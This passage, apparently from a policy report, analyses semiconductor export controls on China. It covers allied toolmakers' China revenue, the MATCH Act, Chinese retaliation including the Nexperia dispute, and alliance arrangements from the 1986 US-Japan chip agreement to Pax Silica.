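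The opposing argument is that YMTC and CXMT lack tools more than customers. A Chinese chipmaker can replace Samsung only if it can make enough good chips, and US controls restrict that too. Samsung could also meet the extra demand by producing more in South Korea, where it can install any tool. And if Washington let Korean fabs in China expand, more advanced machines would be within reach of the Chinese government, and more trained engineers within reach of Chinese recruiters. Know-how is easier to move secretly than machines. South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking DRAM technology to CXMT. Much of that technology came from South Korea, however, so keeping fabs out of China would not have been enough to protect it.

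The critics' case is stronger for NAND than for DRAM. YMTC can compete without EUV machines, so a freeze in Xi'an and Dalian removes some of its most important competition inside China. In DRAM, neither CXMT nor SK Hynix's Wuxi fab has EUV machines, but SK Hynix can use the ones it has in South Korea.

For either kind of memory, a freeze on the Korean fabs helps Chinese rivals most when those rivals can still buy foreign tools. The MATCH Act would limit those purchases but largely spare the Korean-owned fabs. If it passed and allies complied, Samsung and SK Hynix would have much less reason to fear losing their Chinese customers, even if BIS never let them equip another cleanroom in China.

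## What the controls have cost allied toolmakers

US controls hurt Samsung and SK Hynix mainly by keeping them from modernizing some of their factories. ASML and Tokyo Electron have lost sales, but these losses are hard to find in their accounts. ASML had record sales in 2025 and expects them to grow by more than a third in 2026, but it might have sold even more without the controls.

Export controls can affect a toolmaker's sales in four ways:

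- A government forbids a sale that the firm would otherwise have made.
- A Chinese fab that fears a ban buys early, so sales rise now and fall later.
- The firm sells the forbidden machine to a customer in another country.
- A Chinese toolmaker wins the customer and keeps it even if the ban ends.

Suppose a firm would have sold Chinese fabs 20 machines a year for five years, or 100 in all. The fabs expect a ban from the third year, so they buy 35 in each of the first two years and then five a year of the models that remain legal. The firm sells 85 machines, so it loses 15 sales. An analyst who compares the second year with the third will see a drop of 30 machines a year and might put the loss at 90 over three years. If the firm sells ten of the 15 machines elsewhere at the same price, it loses the revenue from only five.

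### China's share of revenue

The table shows how much of their revenue ASML and the American firm Applied Materials earned in China. The figures come from the companies' annual reports, ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* (ASML's machine sales in 2024 and 2025) and CSIS (ASML's total sales in 2025). Applied's financial years end in October.

| Year | ASML, machines only | ASML, all sales | ASML's China revenue | Applied Materials, all sales |
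|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16% | 15% | €2.7 billion | 33% |
| 2022 | 14% | 14% | €2.9 billion | 28% |
| 2023 | 29% | 26% | €7.3 billion | 27% |
| 2024 | 41% | 36% | €10.2 billion | 37% |
| 2025 | 33% | 27% | €8.8 billion | 30% |

China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose from about a quarter in the year to March 2023 to 44% the following year. All three firms therefore became more dependent on China after the October 2022 rules, although Applied faced much tighter restrictions than the other two. Chinese demand seems to have affected these figures more than differences between national rules did.

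China's share jumped from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, according to Caixin Global (2026). Stockpiling explains part of the rise, but ASML also had old orders to fill. According to heise's *Lithography systems*, ASML says it had underserved Chinese customers before 2022, when it couldn't make enough machines for everyone.

Tom's Hardware attributes the 2025 fall in ASML's sales to China to American and Dutch export rules. The rules probably contributed, but sales were likely to fall anyway once Chinese fabs had stockpiled machines and ASML had worked through its backlog. ASML reported in the *Financial performance* chapter of its 2025 annual report that its Chinese sales of DUV machines that year were stronger than it had expected.

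### Two figures for ASML in 2025

Some sources say ASML earned 27% of its 2025 revenue in China and others say 33%. Both figures are right, but they measure different things. ASML's machine sales were €24.5 billion, and its total sales, including service and upgrades, were €32.7 billion:

- machines: 33% × €24.5 billion ≈ €8.1 billion
- all sales: 27% × €32.7 billion ≈ €8.8 billion

Press reports often confuse China's share of ASML's machine sales with its share of ASML's total sales. Stanciuc, citing POLITICO, gives China's share of ASML's revenue as "nearly a third", which is true only of machine sales. Caixin Global's annual series uses the share of machine sales for 2023 and the share of total sales for 2024, so it understates the rise between those years.

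The gap between the two amounts is also a rough estimate of what Chinese customers paid ASML for service and upgrades. It was about €0.7 billion in 2025, or between €0.5 billion and €1 billion allowing for rounding. The same calculation gives about €1.2 billion for 2024. In April 2025 the Dutch began to require licences for upgrades that raise the output of immersion machines, which may explain some of the decline.

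### The forecast for 2026

ASML (2025) predicted in October 2025 that Chinese demand would be "significantly lower" in 2026 than in the previous two years. In July 2026 its finance chief, Roger Dassen, still expected China to provide about 20% of total sales, but he said in ASML's video interview on its second-quarter results (2026) that the total had grown, so expected sales to China had grown too. The extra Chinese demand came mainly from makers of logic chips for the domestic market.

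At the start of 2026, ASML expected total sales of €34–39 billion. A 20% share for China would have been €6.8–7.8 billion. By October ASML expected total sales of €44–45 billion, which raises that 20% to €8.8–9 billion. ASML is therefore on course to sell about as much in China in 2026 as in 2025, and China's share is falling because sales elsewhere are growing.

Sales to China also picked up during the year. Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026) puts them at about €2.7 billion in the third quarter, or 23% of the total.

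### What the firms would have sold without controls

ASML's growth comes mostly from AI. Chipmakers want more EUV machines than it can build, and *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports third-quarter profits of €5 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier. But TSMC would have ordered its EUV machines whether or not the Dutch government let ASML sell to SMIC. AI demand makes up for a forbidden sale only if it lets ASML sell the same machine to another customer, or use the same production capacity to fill another customer's order.

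ASML can now replace lost Chinese sales more easily than in 2025, when demand for ordinary chips outside China was weak and the company would have struggled to find another buyer for an older DUV machine. ASML's managers say they can't fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to Huxiu, and customers have paid large sums in advance to reserve capacity. The company plans to raise its capacity for immersion machines by 30% in 2027, from about 130 in 2026, and may add another 30% in 2028, according to its second-quarter press release (2026). If Chinese fabs stopped buying, other customers would probably take many of their places.

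The effect of the EUV ban is even harder to measure. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, so its accounts show no fall in those sales. Without the ban, SMIC and Huawei might have become large customers. For much of the period, however, ASML's EUV output was so limited that supplying a machine to Shanghai would have delayed a delivery to Taiwan or South Korea.

Allied firms also benefited from backfill and early buying. Up to 2024, the controls as a whole may well have raised Tokyo Electron's sales.

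The most useful estimate of ASML's losses is the company's own. In January 2024, ASML expected the new American and Dutch restrictions to affect 10–15% of its previous year's sales to China, or €0.7–1.1 billion a year. Its sales to China then rose by about 40%, but the estimate could still be right, because they might have risen more without the restrictions. The estimate covers only the new rules on DUV machines and leaves out both EUV machines and any future loss of customers to Chinese competitors.

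Such estimates can be a poor guide to revenue, as Applied Materials' experience shows. In late 2022 Applied said that the American rules could cost it up to $2.5 billion in its 2023 financial year. It probably did lose sales to advanced fabs, but Chinese makers of older chips bought more, and its China revenue that year was about $7.2 billion, almost the same as the year before.

A fair estimate would start with the orders Chinese fabs would have placed for each restricted model. It would then subtract the machines they bought early and those the toolmaker sold elsewhere, and allow for any difference in price. Outsiders lack most of this information, including which customers the Dutch government has turned down. Some fabs presumably never order a machine if they expect ASML to be refused a licence for it. ASML also stopped publishing the value of its new orders in 2026. No public estimate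 seems to make all these adjustments for ASML or Tokyo Electron.

That calculation would still leave out some costs. ASML warns investors in its 2025 annual report that changes in regulation can raise compliance costs, delay new products and force it to change its products.

### The $9 billion at risk under the MATCH Act

People usually cite $1–1.5 billion of service revenue as the cost of the MATCH Act. IO+ contrasts this with "up to $9 billion" in total Chinese sales, which is close to ASML's entire 2025 revenue from China (€8.8 billion, or roughly $10 billion).

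The $9 billion figure is too high as an estimate of the annual loss, because ASML would keep some of its Chinese sales under the House version of the bill and customers elsewhere would buy some of the immersion machines that China could not. But even a much smaller annual loss could add up to more than $9 billion over the bill's five years. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects new Chinese fabs to support demand in 2027 and beyond, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

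The Dutch parliament warned that losing China could slow ASML's research. Suppose ASML had lost all its 2025 Chinese sales and replaced none of them. At its average gross margin of 52.8%, it would have given up:

€8.8 billion × 0.528 ≈ €4.6 billion

That is almost as much as ASML spent on research and development that year. But its operating profit after research spending was €11.3 billion, so it would still have made more than €6 billion. The loss would hurt shareholders, but it would not force ASML to cut its research. The parliament's argument would be stronger if the AI boom ended while the ban was still in force.

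### China's rule on domestic tools

The longest-lasting harm to allied toolmakers could be the loss of Chinese customers to Chinese competitors. So far the risk is much greater in etching, cleaning and deposition than in lithography, where CSIS estimates that Chinese production meets about 1% of China's needs.

The Chinese government requires fabs to buy half of their equipment at home, which now guarantees Chinese toolmakers some customers. Officials have not published the rule, but Reuters reported that they apply it when a chipmaker seeks approval to build or expand a fab, and that they are more flexible about advanced lines, for which Chinese tools are often unavailable.

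CSIS describes the rule as a way to support companies such as Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's best-known lithography firm. For now it probably does more for Chinese makers of other tools. Suppose a fab spends a quarter of its equipment budget on lithography and buys all of that from ASML. To reach 50% overall, it has to spend two-thirds of the remaining budget on Chinese tools:

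50 / 75 ≈ 67%

Tokyo Electron, Screen and the American toolmakers would lose most of those orders. ASML might lose none if the fab found enough Chinese machines for the other steps. Japanese toolmakers' sales in China were already falling by early 2026, and the rule will make it harder for those sales to recover.

### Chinese lithography machines

China's progress in lithography is slower and harder to verify. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. That December, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

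Investors take the possibility seriously. In late July 2026, a rumour of a Chinese breakthrough in DUV lithography briefly sent shares in ASML and Applied Materials down by about 7%, according to Huxiu. But Fouquet said in October that Chinese lithography firms had made no notable progress and lacked motivation, Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) reported.

That same week Dassen warned that the MATCH Act would speed up the development of Chinese competitors. The two statements can both be true, because Chinese fabs have little reason to struggle with an inferior local machine while they can buy ASML's, and a ban would give them a reason. But ASML benefits from both statements, since one reassures its investors and the other might persuade Congress.

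### Whether the controls created the competitors

China wanted its own chipmaking tools long before 2018. SMEE was founded in 2002, and by the end of the 2000s the government was funding research on chipmaking tools. The government set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority in its 2015 plan, *Made in China 2025*. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market, according to IO+.

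China's ambition to make its own chipmaking tools predates the controls, but the controls may have made it easier to achieve. For years the Chinese government could subsidize toolmakers but had trouble persuading fabs to use their machines, because foreign ones worked better. The controls gave fabs their own reason to switch. Chinese toolmakers would have made some of their gains at home since 2020 anyway, as subsidies took effect and their machines improved.

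Comparing types of tool doesn't settle whether controls were the main cause of Chinese progress either. China has made the least progress in lithography, where the ban on EUV machines is complete and controls might be expected to spur the most progress. The technical difficulty of lithography probably outweighs the extra motivation. Controls may also have encouraged Chinese fabs to replace unrestricted machines, because they feared those would be restricted next.

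For an allied toolmaker, the timing matters more than who is to blame. Suppose it sells €9 billion of machines a year to China and will lose the whole market to a Chinese competitor in ten years. A control that forbids €1 billion of those sales each year costs it €10 billion over the decade. If the control also brings the competitor forward by two years, the firm loses €1 billion a year for eight years and then €9 billion a year for two:

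8 × €1 billion + 2 × €9 billion = €26 billion

Most of the cost in the second case comes from the two lost years. If the competitor would have arrived just as soon without the control, the toolmaker loses only the €10 billion of forbidden sales, minus whatever it can sell elsewhere, and ASML's argument against restrictions is much weaker.

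## Chinese retaliation against allied states

Allied governments have to consider how China might respond to their chip controls, perhaps by hurting an unrelated industry. Since 2025, China has punished the Netherlands over control of a chip company and Japan over Taiwan, but so far it has not clearly punished either country for restricting chipmaking tools.

A Chinese measure is retaliation against an ally if it follows an identifiable act by that ally, falls on that ally, and is linked to the act by a statement from Beijing or other good evidence. A general measure, such as a licence requirement for buyers everywhere, may hurt an ally without being aimed at it. A warning does no direct harm unless China carries it out, but it can change an ally's behaviour.

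Much of the harm that China's mineral restrictions did to Dutch companies came from its dispute with the United States and would have happened without the Dutch rules. If the Dutch government treated every restriction as a response to its own rules, it would overestimate the harm the next rule would cause.

| Chinese action | What came before it | Whom it hurt | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure on South Korea, 2016–17 | Seoul agreed to host an American missile defence system | South Korea | Retaliation over missile defence |
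| Gallium and germanium licences, 2023 | Dutch, Japanese and American chip controls | Importers everywhere | General measure |
| Reported threats to Japan, 2024 | American requests for tighter Japanese controls | Nobody directly | Warning over chip controls |
| Rare earth licences, 2025 | American tariffs | Importers everywhere | General measure |
| Export ban on Nexperia's Chinese plant, October 2025 | The Dutch government took powers over the company | Nexperia and carmakers in several countries | Retaliation over control of a company |
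| Dual-use restrictions on Japan, 2026 | The prime minister's remarks on Taiwan | Japan | Retaliation over Taiwan |

### Gallium, germanium and the warnings to Japan

On 3 July 2023 China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips and in optical equipment. The Dutch government had published its controls on chipmaking tools three days earlier, and Japan's were due to take effect that month. Because of this timing, many people linked China's announcement to the Dutch and Japanese controls.

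China applied its 2023 licence requirement for gallium and germanium exports to every destination and said it was not aimed at any country. The United States was also a plausible target, since its chip controls were stricter than its allies' and it was considering more. Chinese exports of both metals fell to zero in August 2023, when the rule took effect, and resumed as officials granted licences. In December 2024 China banned exports of the two metals to the United States alone, which shows that it could single out a country.

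The warnings to Japan were more clearly connected to chipmaking tools. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of these tools. Toyota had reportedly told the Japanese government that it feared losing access to minerals needed to make cars.

Japan added many more tools to its control list in May 2025 despite China's threat of retaliation. Its imports of Chinese magnets collapsed that same month, but The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) attributes the collapse to licence rules that China was introducing worldwide.

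China had announced those rules in April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. They covered seven rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. Suzuki had to stop making one of its cars in Japan because it lacked parts, and European companies also ran short. In October China announced much broader rules. These would have covered some foreign-made goods containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths and required case-by-case review of sales for advanced chipmaking. China suspended them the following month under its trade truce with the United States.

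### How the Dutch intervened at Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and other products, and ships more than 110 billion items a year. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019, when the Netherlands had no formal system for screening such purchases for security risks, according to Morgan Lewis's *Dutch and German regulators scrutinize Nexperia transactions amid US export pressures* (2025).

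BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. The affiliates rule, issued on 29 September 2025, would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia after 60 days because Wingtech owned all of it. The Dutch government had been trying to get Nexperia exempted. Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, would almost certainly have to be replaced first.

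On 30 September the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952. For a year, Nexperia would need permission to move parts of its business or dismiss executives. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) accuses Zhang of improperly transferring assets, money and technology to a foreign entity.

Some of Nexperia's board members separately went to the Enterprise Chamber, a company-law court in Amsterdam. According to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), the court suspended Zhang on 7 October and put nearly all the voting rights on Wingtech's shares under an independent administrator. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court was provisionally concerned, among other things, that Nexperia had broken promises to the Dutch state to change its governance in response to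 the American ownership rule, and that it had placed very large orders with a Chinese sister company in which Zhang had a stake.

CSIS says American pressure over the affiliates rule was part of the reason for the Dutch intervention, while the Dutch government cites only bad management. Both could be right, because the prospect of American restrictions gave Zhang a reason to move business to China and the Dutch government a reason to want him removed. In a February 2026 announcement, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal said it had found indications that Zhang changed the company's strategy under the threat of sanctions. It also said the minister's order had played no role in its decision.

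### The Chinese export ban

On 4 October China prohibited Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished chips and parts. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but packaged most of its chips in China. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* reports that one plant in Dongguan had handled about 70% of shipments. The company told carmakers on 9 October that it could no longer fully guarantee supplies, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia warns of China chip risks German auto industry responds* (2025).

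Honda had to shut plants in Mexico. TrendForce reported that Nissan planned to make about 900 fewer cars at a Japanese plant in the week of 10 November. The Netherlands makes few cars, so much of the damage fell on countries that had taken no part in the decision. That may have made the ban more effective, because it gave other governments a reason to want a quick settlement.

The ban followed both the American affiliates rule and the Dutch order by less than a week, so timing alone can't show which one provoked it. But the American rule affected many Chinese-owned companies, while China's ban covered only Nexperia, which suggests that China was responding to the Dutch order. China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, also told his Dutch counterpart that the Dutch measures had "seriously impacted" the global supply chain, according to WorldECR (2025).

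China relaxed the ban after Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping reached a trade deal at the end of October. Global Trade Alert's *China* treats the ban as revoked on 31 October, but DW reported that the Chinese ministry had offered only to exempt exports that met its criteria. On 19 November the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, suspended his order and called China's steps "a show of goodwill".

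### Nexperia a year later

Nexperia has still not restored its old supply chain, and its Chinese unit now operates separately. In late October 2025, its Dutch head office stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant, so the company's internal dispute prolonged a shortage that the Chinese government had started.

In August 2026 the unit said it was making almost all its chips with Chinese suppliers and had shipped more than 40 billion in eleven months, the Chinese state site China.org.cn reported in *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (2026). If the Dongguan plant used to handle 70% of 110 billion chips a year, the unit's monthly shipments have fallen by a little under half:

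- before: 0.7 × 110 billion / 12 ≈ 6.4 billion a month
- after: 40 billion / 11 ≈ 3.6 billion a month

Nexperia's Dutch side had revenue of $300.3 million in the first quarter of 2026 and remained profitable, according to *Nexperia stays profitable despite China disruption* (van Gerven, 2026). The whole company's revenue was about $500 million a quarter in 2024.

The two sides are also fighting in court. A Chinese court froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and an affiliate, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). In November 2026, Nexperia sought $2 billion in damages from Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese units. That month, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to drop some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says that it will appeal and that the order has no force in China, according to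 Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, still thinks the company's Dutch and Chinese operations could reunite, but he also said that the Dutch business has gained customers who want chips made without China, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). Each side needs the other less as it builds its own supply chain.

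### Japan and Taiwan in 2026

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japanese forces could respond to a Chinese attack on Taiwan. On 6 January 2026 China tightened its controls on dual-use exports to Japan. By late June it had barred 40 Japanese organisations, including subsidiaries of Mitsubishi Electric, from receiving such goods, according to Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*.

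Chinese customs data show that exports to Japan fell sharply for some materials but not others. From January to May, China sent Japan no dysprosium or terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets. It also stopped exporting some forms of tungsten, which is used in cutting tools for car plants. Exports of rare-earth magnets fell by 35% between April and May. Exports of germanium and graphite did not change significantly, and exports of light rare earths continued.

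Japanese companies have coped partly by using stockpiles and scrap. Mitsubishi Materials gets about 70% of its tungsten from recycled material, The Straits Times reported.

China's dual-use export controls on Japanese entities are retaliation against Japan, but Beijing links them to Japan's defence policy. China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026) describes their aim as curbing Japan's "re-militarization and nuclear ambitions". They could still hurt Japanese toolmakers, because chipmaking equipment uses yttrium and China has cut yttrium exports to Japan to a small fraction of their earlier level.

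### South Korea's experience with THAAD

South Korean officials often cite an earlier dispute over THAAD, an American missile defence system that Seoul agreed to host in July 2016. China complained that the system's radar could see into its territory. Lotte, a South Korean conglomerate, provided land for the site. Chinese authorities then closed most of Lotte's supermarkets in China, citing fire safety, and travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea. The number of Chinese visitors fell by nearly half in 2017.

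Beijing denied imposing sanctions, but the timing and the choice of Lotte as a target leave little doubt that it was retaliating over THAAD. China and South Korea agreed to repair relations that October, after Seoul said it was not considering deploying more THAAD batteries, joining an American missile defence network or forming a military alliance with the United States and Japan.

China did not target South Korean memory chips because its own electronics factories needed them. It doesn't appear to have punished South Korea over American chip controls since then. Seoul has given it little reason to, having adopted no comparable controls on chipmaking tools.

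### The laws China can use

China pressured South Korea mostly through informal orders and inspections. It has since written much of this power into law:

- The Export Control Law of 2020 lets the government license or ban exports and respond in kind to countries that misuse their own controls.
- The unreliable entity list, also from 2020, can bar a foreign company from trading with China or investing there.
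- Rules from 2021 let the commerce ministry forbid compliance with foreign laws that it considers unjustified.
- The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 allows the government to freeze assets and refuse visas, and lets Chinese companies sue those who carry out discriminatory foreign measures.

In April 2026 China introduced its *Regulations on Industrial Chain and Supply Chain Security*, which took effect immediately. According to CSIS, they combine existing powers, such as export controls and anti-sanctions provisions, into a single framework. If ASML stopped repairing SMIC's machines because of an American law, SMIC could try to sue it in China, and a Chinese court could freeze ASML's assets there. The court orders against Nexperia came from an ordinary damages case, but they show how quickly a Dutch company can lose control of its Chinese property.

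Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that in August 2026 China took several measures against the United States at once, tightening controls on drone exports, sanctioning American organisations and opening its first national security investigation into imports, which covers printers and copiers with foreign software. Japanese companies make many of these machines, so a measure provoked by the United States could also harm Japan.

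### What Beijing has said about the MATCH Act

China has so far issued only general warnings about the bill. In April its commerce ministry said the MATCH Act would disrupt the world economic order and that China would take "necessary measures" to protect its companies, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. In a July statement reported by Chow, the Chinese embassy objected to the bill but announced no countermeasure. Neither statement threatened the Netherlands or Japan by name.

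China has instead encouraged Dutch opposition to the bill. When Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen visited Beijing in November, the two governments issued a declaration that reaffirmed their dialogue on export controls. This approach makes sense while the Dutch government is lobbying against the bill, because a Chinese threat might make it harder for ministers to argue that they are defending Dutch interests. If the bill passes and the Dutch government complies, China will have less reason to be friendly.

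### Has the threat changed allied policy?

The Nexperia case is the best evidence that Chinese pressure works. The Dutch government suspended its order within seven weeks of the export ban. Just Auto cited a Bloomberg report that the government had been prepared to do so if China resumed shipments. But China got only part of what it wanted, because the court kept Zhang suspended and Wingtech still doesn't control the Dutch company.

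The effect of Chinese retaliation on controls over chipmaking tools is less clear. The Netherlands and Japan both extended their control lists in 2024 and 2025 despite the mineral licences and the reported threats. Neither has stopped its companies from servicing machines in China, a step China had reportedly warned Japan not to take, but lost revenue and gaps in their laws also give them reasons to hold back. Neither government has made a large addition to its national list since the Nexperia ban. This could reflect caution, or they may have already listed the most obvious tools.

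In July 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Beijing hoping to end what he called a "recent period of disagreement" over Nexperia and ASML, according to NL Times' *Netherlands tried to settle Nexperia, ASML disputes on trade visit to China* (2026). Afterwards he still defended Dutch export controls, so the visit suggests a wish for calmer relations more than a change of policy.

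A successful threat is hard to detect because the ally never adopts the control and China never has to retaliate. Suppose Dutch ministers think a ban on servicing has a 15% chance of leading China to cut off an important mineral, which would cost €8 billion. The expected cost is €1.2 billion, more than the roughly €0.7 billion that Chinese customers paid ASML for service and upgrades in 2025. Ministers could therefore reasonably decide against the ban even though they think retaliation is unlikely.

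### Have allies shared the burden?

Allies have mostly offered diplomatic help. During the Nexperia dispute, Germany lobbied Beijing on behalf of its own companies, and the United States got China to promise to resume chip exports as part of their trade deal. That promise was valuable, although an American rule had contributed to the problem. None of the Netherlands' partners appears to have penalized China for the export ban.

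Japan has received less help. The G7 countries promised to reduce their dependence on any single supplier of rare earths by 2030, but that does not help factories that are short of yttrium now. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Japan had asked the United States to press China over yttrium. China's foreign ministry defended the controls in response, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026). The Straits Times suggests that China has kept its restrictions mild enough to avoid an American reaction.

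The United States has also wanted help when China acted against an American company. In 2023, China barred operators of important infrastructure from buying chips from Micron. A month earlier, the Financial Times had reported that Washington wanted Seoul to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from taking Micron's sales. South Korean officials left the decision to the companies. Seoul had received little compensation for its own losses over THAAD, so it had no strong precedent for asking its companies to give up business for an ally.

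## Tying controls to trade deals and supply-chain coalitions

Washington can try to outweigh an ally's fear of Chinese retaliation through issue linkage, which means making its behaviour on one subject depend on what the ally does about another. For example, the United States might lower tariffs on Japanese cars if Japan restricts more chipmaking tools, or threaten to raise them if it doesn't. It could also offer investment or membership of a useful group.

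Tariffs on the disputed goods would often hurt Americans. A 15% tariff on a $200 million EUV machine would add $30 million to the cost of an American fab that has no other supplier. A tariff on European cars would pressure European governments without that drawback.

It is hard to prove that a tariff deal and a new export control are linked, even when they happen in the same year and a link is easy to suspect. They are linked only if one would not have happened without the other.

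### The 1986 semiconductor agreement

The United States used linkage against Japan in the 1980s, mainly to help its own chipmakers. Japanese firms had come to dominate DRAM. American firms accused them of dumping, or selling chips abroad at unfairly low prices, and complained that they themselves could not sell in Japan. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) reports industry figures for 1984, when American firms had 83% of their home market and 55% of Europe's but only 11% of Japan's. Some economists in the Reagan administration doubted that these figures proved unfair treatment, because the industry could not point to any current Japanese trade barrier.

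The Commerce Department opened a dumping case in December 1985 without waiting for a company to complain, partly to gain bargaining power. By March 1986 it had calculated preliminary dumping margins of up to 188% on some memory chips, which importers had to cover with a bond. In May the House of Representatives voted 408–5 to recommend retaliation if talks failed. An American negotiator then told Japan that the cabinet was ready to retaliate, which Irwin thinks was a bluff. The two sides settled at the end of July, just before the department's final rulings were due.

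They signed the agreement on 2 September 1986, according to GATT's *Arrangement Concerning Trade in Semiconductor Products* (1986). It had three main parts:

- Japanese exporters would respect minimum prices in the United States, which the Commerce Department set for each company every quarter.
- Japan would monitor prices in other countries to prevent dumping there.
- Japan would urge its companies to buy more foreign chips.

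In the secret *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), Japan recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would reach "at least slightly above 20 percent" of the Japanese market within five years. Japan considered that this "can be realized", which could be read as a promise or a forecast. Japan later denied guaranteeing a market share, while the United States held Japan to a guarantee but could not show the public the text. The unpublished understanding of 2023 has led to a similar dispute about what allies promised.

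Foreign firms' share of the Japanese market hardly moved in the months after the deal. In March 1987 President Reagan announced 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, the first such action against Japan since World War II. The tariffs took effect on 17 April. In a statement that day (Reagan Library, 1987), Reagan said the government had chosen products that Americans could buy from other suppliers.

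Reagan removed the tariffs in stages as Japan complied. He lifted them on $51 million of goods in June and announced their removal on another $84 million in November, after data showed that dumping in other countries had stopped. Tariffs on the remaining $165 million stayed because foreign firms still had too small a share of the Japanese market, according to his November statement (Reagan Library, 1987). The foreign share reached 20.2% in late 1992, about a year later than envisaged in the letter.

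The pressure achieved much of what Washington wanted, but the American price of a common memory chip almost doubled within weeks of the deal, which angered American computer makers. The European Community also complained, and a GATT panel found in 1988 that Japan's monitoring of prices in other countries broke trade rules.

Security had little to do with it. Irwin found that the Pentagon stayed neutral and the National Security Council opposed trade action against an important ally. Compliance was also easier to measure than it would be for controls on chipmaking tools, because officials could look up prices and market shares every quarter. The Netherlands doesn't publish which ASML customers it has turned down.

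Many Japanese writers blame the agreement for their chip industry's decline from about half of world sales in 1988 to about a tenth by 2019. METI's 2021 semiconductor strategy also lists trade friction with the United States among the causes. Trade friction is only part of the explanation. Japanese firms also fell behind Samsung in investment and were slow to adapt as chip design separated from manufacturing.

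The case still affects how people in Tokyo see American chip policy. *Looking back 20 years to learn lessons from the U.S.-Japan chip war*, from the Institute of Geoeconomics in Tokyo, compares two books called *Chip War*, one from 1989 in which Japan is the challenger and one from 2022 in which China is. Another essay from the institute, *Semiconductor chokepoints define U.S.-China rivalry*, argues that the 2025 tariffs forced countries to ask what gives them strategic strength and how to protect or use it. By that reasoning, Japan should be careful about giving up control over its toolmakers' exports.

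### Chip 4

In March 2022 the United States proposed forming a group with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to discuss supply chain security, research, training and subsidies. The press called it Chip 4. The proposal did not include a common list of export controls, but many South Koreans feared the group would become an alliance against China.

South Korea had the most to lose. China and Hong Kong were buying about 60% of its chip exports, Samsung and SK Hynix had large fabs in China, and the THAAD dispute was still recent. Joining a formal group with Taiwan could also anger Beijing.

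Seoul agreed to take part in a preliminary meeting that September but avoided calling the group an alliance. Senior officials from all four members met online in February 2023 and discussed ways to warn each other of supply problems. By then Washington had already reached its understanding on chipmaking tools with Japan and the Netherlands, although the Netherlands was not a member of Chip 4. The group has not produced any known export controls.

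### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, or "silicon peace", is a State Department initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration when it began in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. Taiwan was not on the June 2026 list of members in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026).

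The Netherlands joined Pax Silica on 23 June 2026. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the declaration in Washington the same week he lobbied against the MATCH Act, as Gore-Langton reported in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (2026). During the trip, he objected to limits on servicing machines that customers already own, according to Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance*. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026) presents membership as a way to attract finance for AI, create jobs and keep the country's lead in chips. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June.

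The *Pax Silica Declaration* does not mention export controls. It comes closest in calling for cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies to protect sensitive technologies", which leaves each country with its own rules. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* notes that the declaration is not legally binding and does not require the Netherlands to pay anything.

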